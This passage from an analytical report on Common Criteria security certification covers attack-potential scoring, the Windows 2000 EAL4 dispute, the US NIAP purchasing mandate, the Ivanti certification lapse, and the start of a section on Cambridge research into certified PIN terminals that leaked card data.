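| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | **14** | **5** | **9** | **12** |
| Attack potential | Moderate | Basic | Basic | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.1 verdict | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

An AI model that anyone can use cheaply looks like standard equipment. One that its developer releases only to selected customers, or that costs $100,000 to run for the purpose, could count as bespoke. A switch that passed despite a flaw could therefore fail because of that flaw once an AI company opened its model to the public or cut its price.

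HAWK is an imperfect guide to network devices. Evaluators would not score that attack, because AVA_VAN excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The two years of review also don't show how long an expert would have needed to find it. But the case does show that a person with AI and without the specialised expertise can find in days something that specialists had missed. The CEM already allows for tools that let people with little expertise carry out attacks, so evaluators can lower their estimates without changing the rules, provided they notice that the old estimates are out of date.

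Laboratories can also use AI. The ICCC programme for September 2026 included *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026), a talk about one laboratory's successes and failures with AI tools. The presenters treated reproducibility as a central difficulty, since another evaluator should be able to repeat a test and get an equivalent result.

### The report and the scheme's review

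The score also determines what happens to a flaw that the evaluators confirm. Under ND iTC's rules, the developer must deal with any flaw that an attacker with Basic potential could exploit. Confirmed flaws from the public databases or from ND iTC's own list count as Basic automatically, so scoring matters mainly for flaws that evaluators or their tools discover. If an attacker would need more than Basic potential to exploit a flaw, the developer can leave it in place unless there is another reason to fix it, such as the way customers typically use the device. The scheme settles any disagreement.

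A flaw left in place becomes a residual vulnerability. The evaluators describe it in their full report to the scheme, along with its score and every other flaw they considered. The public report contains only the identifiers of the known flaws that the database search returned, and statements that the evaluators did the required work and found nothing exploitable with Basic potential. It gives no details of flaws that the evaluators discovered themselves, so the buyer of the switch in the example would not learn that the 14-point flaw existed.

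Under Common Criteria, even the full report may not contain everything the scheme needs for its review, so the scheme can ask for more. The scheme also judges whether the evaluators are technically competent, using criteria that the CEM leaves each scheme to set. The scheme's review is therefore the only independent check on estimates such as "six weeks" or "expert".

### Nine ways an evaluation can fail

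Patel groups the recurring problems into nine classes, from the first draft of the security target to the years after certification.

| Class | What goes wrong | Where it originates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope of the security target | The boundary is too wide, too narrow, or leaves important functions to the environment | Vendor |
| 2. Profile conformance | The product lacks something that the profile demands | Vendor |
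| 3. Requirement coverage | The product behaves differently from the claim, for example by offering nine encryption options when the target lists twelve | Vendor |
| 4. Assurance evidence | Documents or test records do not support the verdict | Vendor and laboratory |
| 5. Cryptography | The vendor cannot validate or explain components that it got from others | Vendor and suppliers |
| 6. Functional test coverage | Tests reach less of the product than the certificate implies | Vendor's design |
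| 7. Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack | Evaluation model |
| 8. Operational guidance | The manual does not lead to the evaluated configuration | Vendor |
| 9. Drift after certification | The product and its settings change while the certificate stays the same | Evaluation model |

Patel drew on the standard and its profiles, published security targets and certification reports, earlier research, and personal experience. Patel included a failure only if it recurred across vendors, corresponded to an identifiable work unit, and could have been prevented by a product team. Patel makes no claims about how often each failure occurs. The first-hand evidence comes from one evaluator at one laboratory under one national scheme, and Patel had the least direct experience of vulnerability analysis. The failure classes are best read as a list of things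 to look for.

According to Patel, seven of the nine result from decisions the product team controls, usually made long before the laboratory starts work. Somebody chose the profile without comparing it with the product, copied claims from an older security target, or wrote the manual without access to a device. Most of the remedies take little effort. A vendor can run the published tests itself and have a newcomer set up a device from the manual alone. Patel's favourite proposal is a command that shows administrators whether the device is still in its evaluated configuration.

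"Preventable" describes some of the seven better than others. A vendor can correct its own manual but may not be able to make a chip supplier explain where the random numbers come from. Poor test records can also be the laboratory's fault.

The other two classes, vulnerability analysis and drift, arise from the evaluation model, and Patel concedes that vendors can only reduce them. The distinction is sound, although it fits poorly with the rule that every class had to be preventable by a product team. Products soon change from the version and configuration that a certificate covers. Vulnerability analysis is limited by time, sources and the attacker's assumed strength, and no work unit can instruct an evaluator to find an unknown flaw. A vendor could follow all of Patel's advice and still sell the example switch with its 14-point flaw, because the profile does not require evaluators to test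 for attacks above Basic.

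## Windows 2000 at level EAL4: what an assurance level does not say

The ND iTC fixes the assurance requirements for network devices, so a switch vendor doesn't choose a level. In other evaluations the vendor picks one of the seven evaluation assurance levels, and buyers often take the number as a rating of the product's strength. The best-known dispute over this reading is about Windows 2000, Microsoft's operating system for business computers.

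Microsoft (2002) announced the certificate on 29 October 2002, after what it called a "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment". The level was EAL4, augmented with a requirement for procedures to receive reports of security flaws, correct the flaws and send out the fixes. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in the announcement that certification to such levels "should be a top criterion for all software purchases". Mike Nash, a Microsoft vice president, spoke of "the highest level of security evaluation" in an interview the company published. The scale has three levels above EAL4, though according to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), EAL4 was the highest at which commercial laboratories worked under the US scheme.

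Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a US contractor, prepared the security target for Microsoft. SAIC's accredited laboratory then evaluated Windows against that target, and the Aerospace Corporation reviewed the work for the scheme.

### A profile for cooperative users

Windows 2000 conformed to the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (CAPP, 1999), which the NSA derived from class C2 of the 1985 Orange Book. A conforming system must identify its users, let them decide who may open their files, record security-relevant actions, and clear old data from memory and disks before another user gets the space.

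NSA said the profile was for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security", and not for places facing "determined attempts by hostile and well funded attackers". The profile lists no threats. NSA instead derived the profile's objectives from three policies: only authorised people may use the system, they may see only what they need to know, and they must answer for their actions.

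Two of the profile's seven assumptions matter most here. Under A.COOP, authorised users are "expected to act in a cooperating manner in a benign environment". Under A.PEER, every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security rules. An office that browsed the web or exchanged email with another company could not meet A.PEER, because it did not manage the computers at the other end.

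SAIC's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) kept all seven assumptions and added nine threats, three policies and a range of functions. The threats include tampering with audit records and a fake login screen that collects passwords. None of them mentions malicious software that arrives by email or from a website.

The official documents also contradict each other on whether users can be trusted. NIAP wrote that users "are not expected to be trustworthy" and might try to get round the security controls. A week earlier, SAIC had cited cooperative users in the security target as one of the reasons why EAL4 was sufficient. For a buyer worried about dishonest employees, the security target is the safer guide, because the laboratory evaluated Windows against it.

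### What was in the evaluated configuration

| | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Editions | Professional, Server and Advanced Server, each with Service Pack 3 and one named fix | Datacenter Server; any later service pack or fix |
| Hardware | Eight Compaq and Dell models, with their disks, screens and network adaptors | Cables and equipment between the computers |
| Functions | Logins, file permissions, audit logs, file encryption, encrypted network connections, and Active Directory, the central database of users and computers | Email services, web-based applications, firewall functions, and services for issuing digital certificates |
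| Network | Stand-alone computers, or Windows 2000 networks under one management | Systems under anyone else's management |

Exclusion from the evaluation is not evidence of weakness. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* points out that Datacenter Server used the same operating system files, apart from a few device drivers. But many businesses bought a Windows server to run email or a website, and the certificate gave them no assurance about those services.

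Buyers also had to reproduce the evaluated settings. *Chapter 3* of Microsoft's guide to secure configuration covers passwords and accounts, audit logs, system services, the file system, shared folders and the registry, where Windows stores its settings. Microsoft supplied a checklist and templates that automated most of the configuration. The trade magazine column *Windows and Common Criteria* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003) concluded that certification meant Windows 2000 was "securable", which is different from secure.

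### The seven levels

The table shows what each level adds in the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria. "Semi-formal" describes a notation with restricted syntax and defined meanings, and "formal" describes a mathematical one.

| Level and official name | Design evidence | Testing | Vulnerability analysis and attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Basic description of the interfaces; manuals | Evaluators run their own tests | AVA_VAN.1, Basic |
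| EAL2, structurally tested | Adds a basic design and a description of the security architecture | Developer supplies test results; evaluators repeat a sample and add their own tests | AVA_VAN.2, Basic |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | Adds a fuller design, down to subsystems | Developer shows that the tests cover every described interface and the basic design | AVA_VAN.2, Basic |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Adds a complete interface description, a design divided into modules, and source code, part of which evaluators examine | As at EAL3 | AVA_VAN.3, Enhanced-Basic |
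| EAL5, semi-formally verified designed and tested | Adds semi-formal descriptions and well-structured code | Tests extend to the individual modules | AVA_VAN.4, Moderate |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | Adds a formal model of selected security policies, a complete mapping between design and code, and minimal complexity | Developer shows rigorously that the tests cover the interfaces | AVA_VAN.5, High |
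| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | Adds a formal specification and formal high-level design | Tests extend to the code; evaluators repeat all the developer's tests | AVA_VAN.5, High |

Controls on the developer's own work also become stricter at higher levels. From EAL3 up, for instance, the developer must document how it protects the product from tampering during development.

Every cell concerns evidence or checking, because the levels contain only assurance requirements. No level requires a product to encrypt anything, withstand malicious email or work safely on the internet. The security claims evaluated at a very high level may even be narrow. Common Criteria notes that EAL7 is practical only for products with "tightly focused security functionality", because the formal analysis is so extensive.

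The last column includes the strength of an attacker, but evaluators count an attack only if it defeats a claimed function in the intended environment. The Windows evaluation followed version 2.1 of the standard, in which EAL4 required resistance to attackers with "low" attack potential. An attack that worked only from a computer outside the organisation's control contradicted A.PEER and would not have counted against Windows, however easy it was.

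SAIC's explanation of why Microsoft sought EAL4 confirms that the level was not based on an estimate of the danger from attackers. The profile required only EAL3. SAIC first argued that good commercial development practice was enough, given cooperative users, conscientious administrators and locked rooms. It then explained that EAL4 was preferred to EAL3 because the aim was the highest level feasible with current development practices. That reason concerns Microsoft's capacity to produce evidence.

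### Shapiro's criticism

Within days of the announcement, a critique by Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, was circulating on mailing lists. Shapiro, in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, argued as follows:

1. A level expresses confidence that a product meets a set of requirements. A buyer who does not know the requirements learns nothing useful from it. If someone needs software that paints the screen black, a program that very reliably paints it red is no help at any level.
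2. The requirements in CAPP are weak. In plain English, they mean that the owner should not connect the computer to the internet, run email, or install software from a developer who is not completely trustworthy.
3. EAL4 itself demands little. Evaluators review documents about the software without having to examine the software, like an auditor who confirms that the paperwork is present and never checks the figures.
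4. Greater assurance therefore adds almost nothing in this case. Microsoft spent millions of dollars to give buyers good reason to believe that Windows 2000 met an inadequate set of requirements.

Shapiro had a stake in the matter as a developer of EROS, a research operating system that Shapiro promotes in the article as far more secure. But Shapiro conceded that CAPP was the most complete operating system profile available and that commercial Unix systems were no better.

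The first step is correct and follows directly from the contents of the levels. The second is mostly correct. NSA's description excludes hostile and well-funded attackers, A.PEER excludes the internet, and SAIC put email services outside the evaluation. The warning about installing software requires more interpretation. NSA had written that the profile does not fully address malicious "system development", which does not necessarily include the maker of a word processor. Still, the file permissions in CAPP depend on who the user is, so a malicious program that a user starts can normally open any file that user can.

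The third step is wrong as Shapiro stated it. Jarvis replied in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004) that EAL4 required evaluators to examine part of the source code, and to take a larger sample if the first one raised concerns. The Windows security target lists this requirement, together with independent tests and attempts to break in. Shapiro was more generous in a message to the mailing-list thread *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002), where he called the gap between EAL3 and EAL4 "significant and meaningful" because at EAL4 evaluators really study the design. Microsoft, by contrast, overstated the source-code review. It credited SAIC in its announcement with "exhaustive testing at the source-code level", although the security target required evaluators to examine only a subset of the code.

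Correcting the third step barely weakens the conclusion, because CAPP's assumption of a benign network would still have applied even if the evaluators had read every line of Windows code.

### The case for the certificate

The evaluation did establish that Windows had real and useful security functions, such as file permissions and audit logs. Windows also requires users to press Ctrl-Alt-Delete before they log in, so that a program imitating the login screen cannot collect their passwords. According to NIAP, SAIC's evaluators ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on each of five configurations, including a stand-alone workstation and a domain controller, the server that manages a network's accounts. They then wrote their own tests, partly for areas they thought Microsoft had covered poorly or missed. Nash argued that Windows also compared well with its rivals, because Sun's Solaris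 had a certificate against the same profile but for fewer uses.

The scheme also published the security target, so anyone could read the evaluation's assumptions and exclusions. NIAP's report opens with a notice that it is neither an endorsement nor a warranty, and an appendix explains two decisions that went in Microsoft's favour. CAPP called for both a way to choose which events to record and a way to search the records afterwards, and NIAP decided that either one was enough. CAPP also required a means of testing the hardware underneath the operating system. Microsoft and SAIC argued that this requirement did not apply because the evaluation already included the hardware, and NIAP agreed "after considerable discussion".

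This openness lets a reader check the reasoning and find an inconsistency. In one chapter, SAIC explains that Windows relies on no "underlying abstract machine", the standard's term for such hardware, but in the rationale it argues that the remaining requirements ensure that this machine is "operating correctly". The second statement seems to be left over from the profile's argument, which had included the omitted requirement. The inconsistency probably didn't affect anyone's security, but it remained in the final version of a document that the laboratory and the scheme had both reviewed.

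Microsoft also had later versions of Windows evaluated. Windows XP and Server 2003 received EAL4 certificates in December 2005, and Vista and Server 2008 later reached the same level, according to Microsoft's *Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 are Common Criteria Certified at EAL4+*. Repeated evaluation keeps the certified versions closer to those on sale and gives a company that expects another evaluation a reason to keep its design documents in order. It does not necessarily make the claims more ambitious. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) responded to the 2005 certificates by quoting CAPP's assumption about a single management domain and advising readers to keep such assumptions in mind.

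The published documents therefore show that neither Microsoft nor the scheme concealed the limits, but they do not answer Shapiro's main objection that a level 4 result against this profile gave most buyers little information about the dangers they faced.

### Few claims at EAL4, many claims at EAL2

Suppose a medical practice needs a server for patient records and finds two certified products. In the security target for product A, the vendor assumes an isolated network and cooperative staff, and claims logins, file permissions and an audit log. Product A is certified at EAL4. In the security target for product B, the vendor assumes an internet connection and claims the same three functions, plus encrypted remote access and a barrier that stops one program from reading another's files. Product B is certified at EAL2.

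| Event | Product A, EAL4 | Product B, EAL2 |
|---|---|---|
| A curious receptionist tries to open a restricted file | Claimed. Evaluators studied a detailed design and some source code | Claimed. Evaluators studied a basic design and no source code |
| Somebody intercepts a doctor's connection from home | No claim. The target assumes that such connections do not exist | Claimed, with EAL2 evidence |
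| A malicious attachment tries to copy the patient database | No claim | Claimed, with EAL2 evidence |
| Attack potential that the claimed functions must resist | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |

If the practice keeps the server in a locked room with no outside connection, product A is the better choice on this evidence. The receptionist is then the main danger, and evaluators have checked product A's file permissions more thoroughly.

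If doctors work from home, the practice should prefer product B. Evaluators at EAL2 may well have missed a flaw in its encryption, so the practice has only moderate reason to trust it, but product A's evaluation gives no reason to trust its encryption. Product A might contain excellent encryption that its vendor left out of the security target to save money, but the practice cannot learn this from the certificate. Even an attack on product A's remote access that scored 0 points, the easiest possible, would be consistent with the EAL4 result.

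The level is useful only after the buyer has compared the claims and the assumptions. A buyer who first discards everything below EAL4 would eliminate the product that suits an internet connection.

### When a higher level does mean more security

Defenders of the levels accept this but make a conditional claim. In *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*, a survey of the standard and its adoption, Sun, Li and colleagues (2022) write that a level does not measure a product's security, but that if two products have the same necessary security features in their security targets, the one with the higher level is more secure. Shapiro made a similar concession for products evaluated against the same profile.

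For this to hold, the two security targets must have the same threats, assumptions, boundary and settings as well as the same features, so that they differ only in their assurance requirements. Two vendors can claim the same login function even though only one assumes an isolated network, or only one includes the login server in the boundary.

Even then, a higher level is better evidence about a product but does not by itself make the product better. In an invented example, two products each start with a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw. An EAL2 evaluation finds such a flaw 40% of the time, an EAL4 evaluation finds it 70% of the time, and the vendors repair whatever the evaluators find. The chance that a flaw survives is 50% × 60% = 30% at EAL2 and 50% × 30% = 15% at EAL4. A buyer who knows nothing else should choose the EAL4 product, as Sun and colleagues advise. But if the EAL2 vendor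 is more careful and its product had only a 20% chance of a flaw to begin with, the chance that one survives is 20% × 60% = 12%, which makes the EAL2 product safer.

A higher level also does not always require resistance to a stronger attacker. EAL2 and EAL3 require the same vulnerability analysis, as do EAL6 and EAL7. Within each pair, the higher level's additional assurance comes from design evidence, tests and controls on development.

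The conditional claim is therefore sound as a rule for choosing between products that are alike in every other known respect. Buyers can seldom apply it. Windows 2000 and Solaris shared a profile, but SAIC had added threats and functions to the Windows target and removed two requirements, so a difference in level between the two systems would not have settled which was more secure. (Whether products with higher levels have fewer known vulnerabilities in practice is a statistical matter, which comes up with the smart card chips.)

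### Why buyers read the number as a strength rating

Part of the explanation is probably historical. A higher Orange Book class meant more protection as well as more checking, whereas a higher Common Criteria level means only more checking. Buyers used to asking for "a C2 system" could easily ask for "an EAL4 system" and assume that the level also described its protection.

The standard's own descriptions encourage this. Common Criteria recommends EAL1 where "the threats to security are not viewed as serious", EAL6 for "high-risk situations" and EAL7 for "extremely high-risk situations". This is sensible advice, because people with more to lose need stronger evidence, but a reader can easily conclude that an EAL6 product is built to withstand greater dangers. The names are confusing too. A commenter on the blog post *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification* (Schneier, 2005) took "semi-formally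 verified" at EAL5 to mean "barely tested". In the mailing-list discussion, Shapiro complained of "grade inflation" in the vocabulary and recommended reading the "moderate" level of risk in CAPP as "low".

Vendors have little reason to correct the mistake. Microsoft's technical page on the Windows certification, the *Overview*, correctly defined a higher level as more confidence that the security functions work. But the phrase about the highest level appeared in the interview with Nash. A comment under TaoSecurity's post quotes another vendor advertising its EAL4+ certificate as "far stronger than other vendors' EAL4 ratings". The plus sign means only that the evaluation included some assurance requirement beyond the standard package. For Windows 2000, the added requirement covered procedures for handling reported flaws.

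A number is also much easier to use than a security target. The Windows target runs to more than ninety pages, and a purchasing officer can put "EAL4" into a tender without opening it. Jarvis said that people who compare products by level alone are misusing the standard and should read the security targets. That is good advice, but it leaves the work to the people least able to do it. The standard gives buyers a one-digit summary of how thorough the checking was but no equally short summary of the claims or assumptions, so they compare the digit. The US scheme later moved away from levels.

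Shapiro suggested a smaller remedy, writing the Windows result as "CAPP/EAL4". A buyer would then know which requirements to look up, but would still have to read the security target to find the exclusions, such as email and web applications.

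## The United States purchasing mandate and the move away from levels

From 1 July 2002, US government agencies could buy a commercial security product for a national security system only if it had passed an approved evaluation. This rule, National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Policy No. 11 (NSTISSP 11), came from a federal committee now called the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS). It had been in force for only a few months when Microsoft announced the Windows 2000 certificate in October 2002.

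Commercial products were replacing equipment built by the NSA, and the committee wanted some assurance that they would "perform as advertised". According to CNSS's *NSTISSP No. 11, Revised Fact Sheet* (2003), the committee issued the policy in January 2000, told agencies to prefer evaluated products from January 2001, and made evaluation compulsory from July 2002. A product could qualify through a certificate from the international recognition arrangement, a certificate from NIAP, or NIST's validation programme for encryption. Products the government developed for itself had to be evaluated by the NSA or under a process the NSA approved.

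### Who is bound

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025) defines a national security system as one that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, code-breaking and encryption, military command, weapons or other critical missions, or one that holds classified information. The definition excludes routine administrative systems, such as an unclassified payroll system. *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)* (Larsen, Burton and colleagues, 2006) notes that the Department of Defense also had to buy evaluated products for its other systems, but the rest of the government could use its own criteria to choose products for such systems.

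The 2003 rules exempted products that agencies already owned. CNSS allowed no blanket waivers, but the head of the agency buying a product, or a delegate, could defer compliance for that product in one application, normally for up to a year. The agency had to explain why no evaluated product would do and require the vendor, as a condition of purchase, to submit the product for evaluation. Agencies could not defer compliance for encryption products. If a product bought under a deferral later failed its evaluation, CNSS recommended removing it, but the agency's chief information officer could accept the risk and keep it.

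CNSS replaced the policy with CNSSP 11 in June 2013. In its brochure, NIAP (2023) highlights the new policy's preference for layered solutions, in which two or more evaluated commercial products protect the same information. The current version dates from 28 February 2025. According to *CNSSP-11*, a summary by the storage vendor Ampex, it covers both dedicated security products and ordinary products with security functions such as access control. In 2002 any certificate under the recognition arrangement was enough, but agencies must now choose commercial products from NIAP's Product Compliant List, so NIAP decides which products qualify.

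### Two reviews in 2006

The mandate quickly created demand. NIAP had about 20 evaluated products in January 2002 and 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. These figures come from *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

GAO surveyed 24 federal agencies, all of which replied, and interviewed vendors, laboratories, industry associations and officials. It looked at supporting documents but did not verify the agencies' answers. Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported benefits. Eleven said the availability of evaluated products had helped them decide what to buy, and nine valued the documentation. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed products.

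NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, and that these led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory had found errors in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated. But ten of the 18 agencies had trouble buying what they needed. All ten complained that the list lacked the latest versions, and seven complained that it lacked products they needed.

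GAO's most important finding was that nobody was measuring whether the programme worked. NIAP had not collected data on the flaws laboratories found or the resulting fixes, partly because laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors. The figure of two or three fixes therefore seems to have been officials' estimate. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary statistics, and the Department of Defense agreed.

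Such statistics would have answered only part of the question, because a count of fixes does not show how many flaws remained or whether the vendor would have found the fixed ones without an evaluation. GAO also noted that a vendor could respond to a flaw by removing the affected feature from the evaluation. Comparing the flaws later discovered in certified and uncertified products of the same type would be more informative.

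Larsen and colleagues reviewed NIAP for the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, examining over 750 comments from people involved with the programme. They concluded that it provided a useful service, but they could not find enough evidence for a rigorous business case, or reliable evidence that any alternative was better.

They also found that the growing number of evaluations was using up money that NIAP needed for protection profiles, testing tools and research. The mandate had therefore increased the number of products that laboratories checked against vendors' claims, while leaving less money for deciding what those claims should be. According to GAO, NIAP had also lost about ten specialists in a single year from the group that reviewed laboratories' work, and replacements took one to two years to train.

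### From levels to profiles

At the time of GAO's review, a vendor could still write its own security target without using a profile. NIAP now requires vendors to conform exactly to a profile it has approved. The table compares the old approach at EAL4 with the new one, using the network device profile as the example.

| | Vendor's own target at EAL4 | Exact conformance to the network device profile |
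|---|---|---|
| Claims | The vendor chooses them | The profile's authors choose them, leaving the vendor some options |
| Tests | Evaluators devise their own and repeat some of the developer's | The profile's authors prescribe most of them |
| Design evidence | Complete interface description, modular design and source code | Security target, manuals and some supplementary material |
| Attacker the product must resist | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |

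Certificates also expire sooner. NIAP's typically last two years, with a possible third, and up to five years for some kinds of product, according to *Secure by Design/Secure to Market/Secure by Default*, a presentation by the scheme's director (Rolf, 2023).

The main argument for the change was comparability. *EAL Certification is Dead*, by the vendor Forum Systems, reports that companies drew a narrow boundary around the evaluated part of a product and then advertised a high level without mentioning the boundary. The Windows 2000 dispute supports this account, although Microsoft and NIAP had published the limits. Exact conformance removes most of a company's freedom to choose the boundary.

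Profiles should also make evaluations faster, because vendors write fewer design documents and can run the prescribed tests in advance. The time saved is uncertain. Patel, writing long after the change, still describes evaluations in general as taking months to years.

The objection is that evaluators no longer examine products as deeply, and for network devices this is true. An attack that scores 12 points, for example, would fail a product at EAL4 but not under the network device profile. The consultancy Corsec defends NIAP's approach as "Different, Not Less Secure" in *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*. This is fair to say of products, since less checking does not make a product worse. Some of the prescribed checks are also stricter than a general level requires. Rolf cites NIAP's rule that where NIST offers testing for a product's encryption algorithms, NIST must validate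 them before NIAP issues a certificate. But a buyer worried about a subtle design error or a hidden function in the code gets less assurance than from a full EAL4 evaluation of the same claims.

For most buyers of ordinary network equipment, the change was probably an improvement, because relevant claims matter more to them than a deeper check. The case is weaker for products that protect especially valuable secrets, because their buyers need both relevant claims and deep analysis. The NSA partly compensates through the programme described in its *Commercial Solutions for Classified*, under which agencies layer commercial products to protect classified information. Each product has to be on NIAP's list, and the NSA can require stronger options that the profile leaves to the vendor.

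### The 2014 cap on recognition

The international arrangement moved in the same direction. Its members had accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. A new version, ratified on 8 September 2014, set the present limit of EAL2 for certificates without a collaborative protection profile, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a notice from the German scheme. Certificates issued under the earlier arrangement remained valid abroad.

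A new EAL4 certificate with no collaborative profile, like the one for Windows 2000, would therefore count only as EAL2 in other member countries, which need not recognise the additional analysis the vendor paid for. Collaborative profiles avoid this problem because members have agreed on the requirements beforehand, but they exist only for some kinds of product.

The cap makes certificates more uniform but reduces one of the arrangement's original benefits. A vendor that wants to sell to the US government needs a certificate against a profile that NIAP accepts, while a buyer elsewhere may ask for a level that NIAP no longer awards. European law has since added another set of requirements. The September 2026 ICCC programme included a panel called "Common Criteria Challenges in Mutual Recognition: Is It Getting Any Better?", led by Jonathan Rolf, who had retired as NIAP's director, and a talk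 called "Bringing Back the Common in Common Criteria". The arrangement is still attracting members, and Common Criteria announced that Cyprus joined in August 2025.

### A remote-access product certified as a network device

In February 2024 NIAP certified two products from the software company Ivanti, despite flaws that attackers were already exploiting. One was Connect Secure, a virtual private network (VPN) product through which employees reach their organisation's network over an encrypted connection. The other, Policy Secure, controls which users and devices may enter a network. The DoD Office of Inspector General reconstructed the sequence:

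| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–6 October 2023 | The laboratory searches public sources for known vulnerabilities |
| 15 December 2023 | The laboratory completes its evaluation reports |
| 10 January 2024 | Ivanti discloses two serious vulnerabilities for which it has no patch |
| 19 January 2024 | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, orders civilian agencies to act on them |
| 29 January 2024 | The NSA issues an emergency directive for national security systems |
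| 6 February 2024 | The laboratory searches again and partly retests the patched products |
| 8 February 2024 | Ivanti discloses a fifth vulnerability and begins to replace its earlier patches |
| 23 February 2024 | NIAP certifies both products |

NIAP officials said they had relied on the laboratory's statement that Ivanti had patched the flaws, and did not know about the fifth one. NIAP's procedures did not require a final search for new vulnerabilities or a check for government directives against the product.

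The Inspector General also found that Ivanti had chosen to have Connect Secure evaluated against the network device profile instead of the VPN profile. The laboratory therefore did not test the main function customers bought the product for. NIAP's list did not clearly show which features the laboratory had tested. NIAP replied that buyers were responsible for reading the documents and using only certified features.

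The choice of profile may not have caused the other problem. Ivanti disclosed the flaws after the laboratory's first search, so the VPN profile's tests might have missed them too. The choice was unusual, since evaluators had used a VPN profile for more than 97% of the listed VPN products. The Inspector General described the danger to national security systems as possible and did not identify any agency that had bought the products because of the listing.

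NIAP was slow to correct the mistake. The Inspector General's staff told it about the problem in May 2024, but both products were still on the list at the end of July 2025. NIAP then removed the versions it had certified in February 2024. When the Inspector General's report appeared in September 2025, two newer versions, certified in June 2025, were still listed.

NIAP changed several rules during the audit. In February 2025 it began to require a profile that covers a product's core functionality, which it defines as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed", as quoted by the laboratory company atsec. In May it told laboratories to consult CISA's website, and in July it gave itself clearer powers to withdraw certificates from products that a law or directive prohibits. It also agreed to search for new vulnerabilities before listing a product, and promised that by February 2026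 the list would show which features laboratories had and had not tested.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

*US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025) reports that NIAP had 52 protection profiles and more than 250 products on its list in March 2025. Laboratories completed 81 evaluations in fiscal year 2024, up from 77 the year before, and nearly half were of network devices. Rolf called the programme the "CNSSP 11 Enforcement Mechanism".

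Much of the current work is updating profiles. Under the transition rules summarised by atsec (2023), new exact-conformance evaluations can start under the old edition of the standard only until 31 December 2026. Evaluations under the 2022 edition may use older profiles for one more year. NIAP is also adding requirements on software supply chains and on encryption designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

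### What the mandate buys and what it distorts

A mandate gives vendors a reason to pay for evaluations that few customers would demand individually. Other buyers can also benefit, because anyone can read the programme's profiles and security targets. Ten of the agencies in the 2006 survey had used the programme to buy products for systems outside the mandate.

It also lets the government change a whole market. Rolf describes how this works for quantum-resistant encryption. NIST first publishes an algorithm and starts testing products that use it. NIAP then adds the algorithm to its profiles as the preferred option. New products must meet the updated profile, and certified ones must do so at their next update. Later, NIAP removes the older algorithms. A vendor that ignores the change eventually loses access to national security customers, so the government does not have to negotiate with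 each company.

The same pressure encourages vendors to seek the certificate for its own sake. Patel reports that when vendors get into trouble with a profile, it is almost always because they chose it for market access before checking whether the product could meet it. Consultants may also look for the smallest set of claims that a laboratory can evaluate. Exact conformance limits this within a profile, but Ivanti's case shows that a vendor could still make the evaluation less relevant by choosing a different profile.

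Buyers have a similar incentive, because a purchasing officer must choose from the list and may reasonably take a listing as the end of the security check. CNSS never intended this, and its 2003 rules required a separate review of the whole system in which the product would run. But the mandate makes the listing compulsory and leaves whoever reads the documents to answer the harder question of whether the tested features are the ones the agency will use.

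The new rule on core functionality should prevent another case as clear as Ivanti's. But the rule still depends on how the vendor markets the product, and an agency may rely on a function the vendor advertises as secondary. For example, a buyer who uses a firewall mainly for its VPN has to check that the laboratory tested the VPN.

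## Certified PIN terminals and who pays for the evaluation

An agency that buys from NIAP's list can read a product's security target before it pays. Shoppers who type a PIN into a card terminal cannot do this, and they do not choose the terminal, but criminals can take money from their accounts if it leaks their card details. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), of the University of Cambridge, showed that two of the most widely used terminals in Britain could leak both card details and PINs, although both had passed security evaluations. They criticised the terminals' design and the way the payment industry had arranged the evaluations.

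### The two terminals

In the British "Chip and PIN" system, a customer inserts a smart card and types a PIN, which the terminal sends to the card's chip to check. The cards that British banks issued at the time could not receive an encrypted PIN, so the terminal sent it unencrypted. The card also sent the terminal a copy of the data on its magnetic strip. Someone who intercepted the PIN and the strip data could make a card with only a magnetic strip and use it at cash machines abroad, and at some in Britain. Cards that supported encryption existed, but Drimer and colleagues estimated that the cheaper cards without it saved the banks perhaps $1 each across 70 million accounts.

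The researchers bought two Ingenico i3300 terminals and two Dione Xtremes online for under $20 each. They took one of each model apart and attacked the other. Both models protected cryptographic keys fairly well. The Ingenico, for example, had a switch that detected an opened case and a sensor mesh that detected drilling. But neither adequately protected the connection between terminal and card. The researchers tapped it with cheap improvised tools, and with practice they could attach the tap within minutes.

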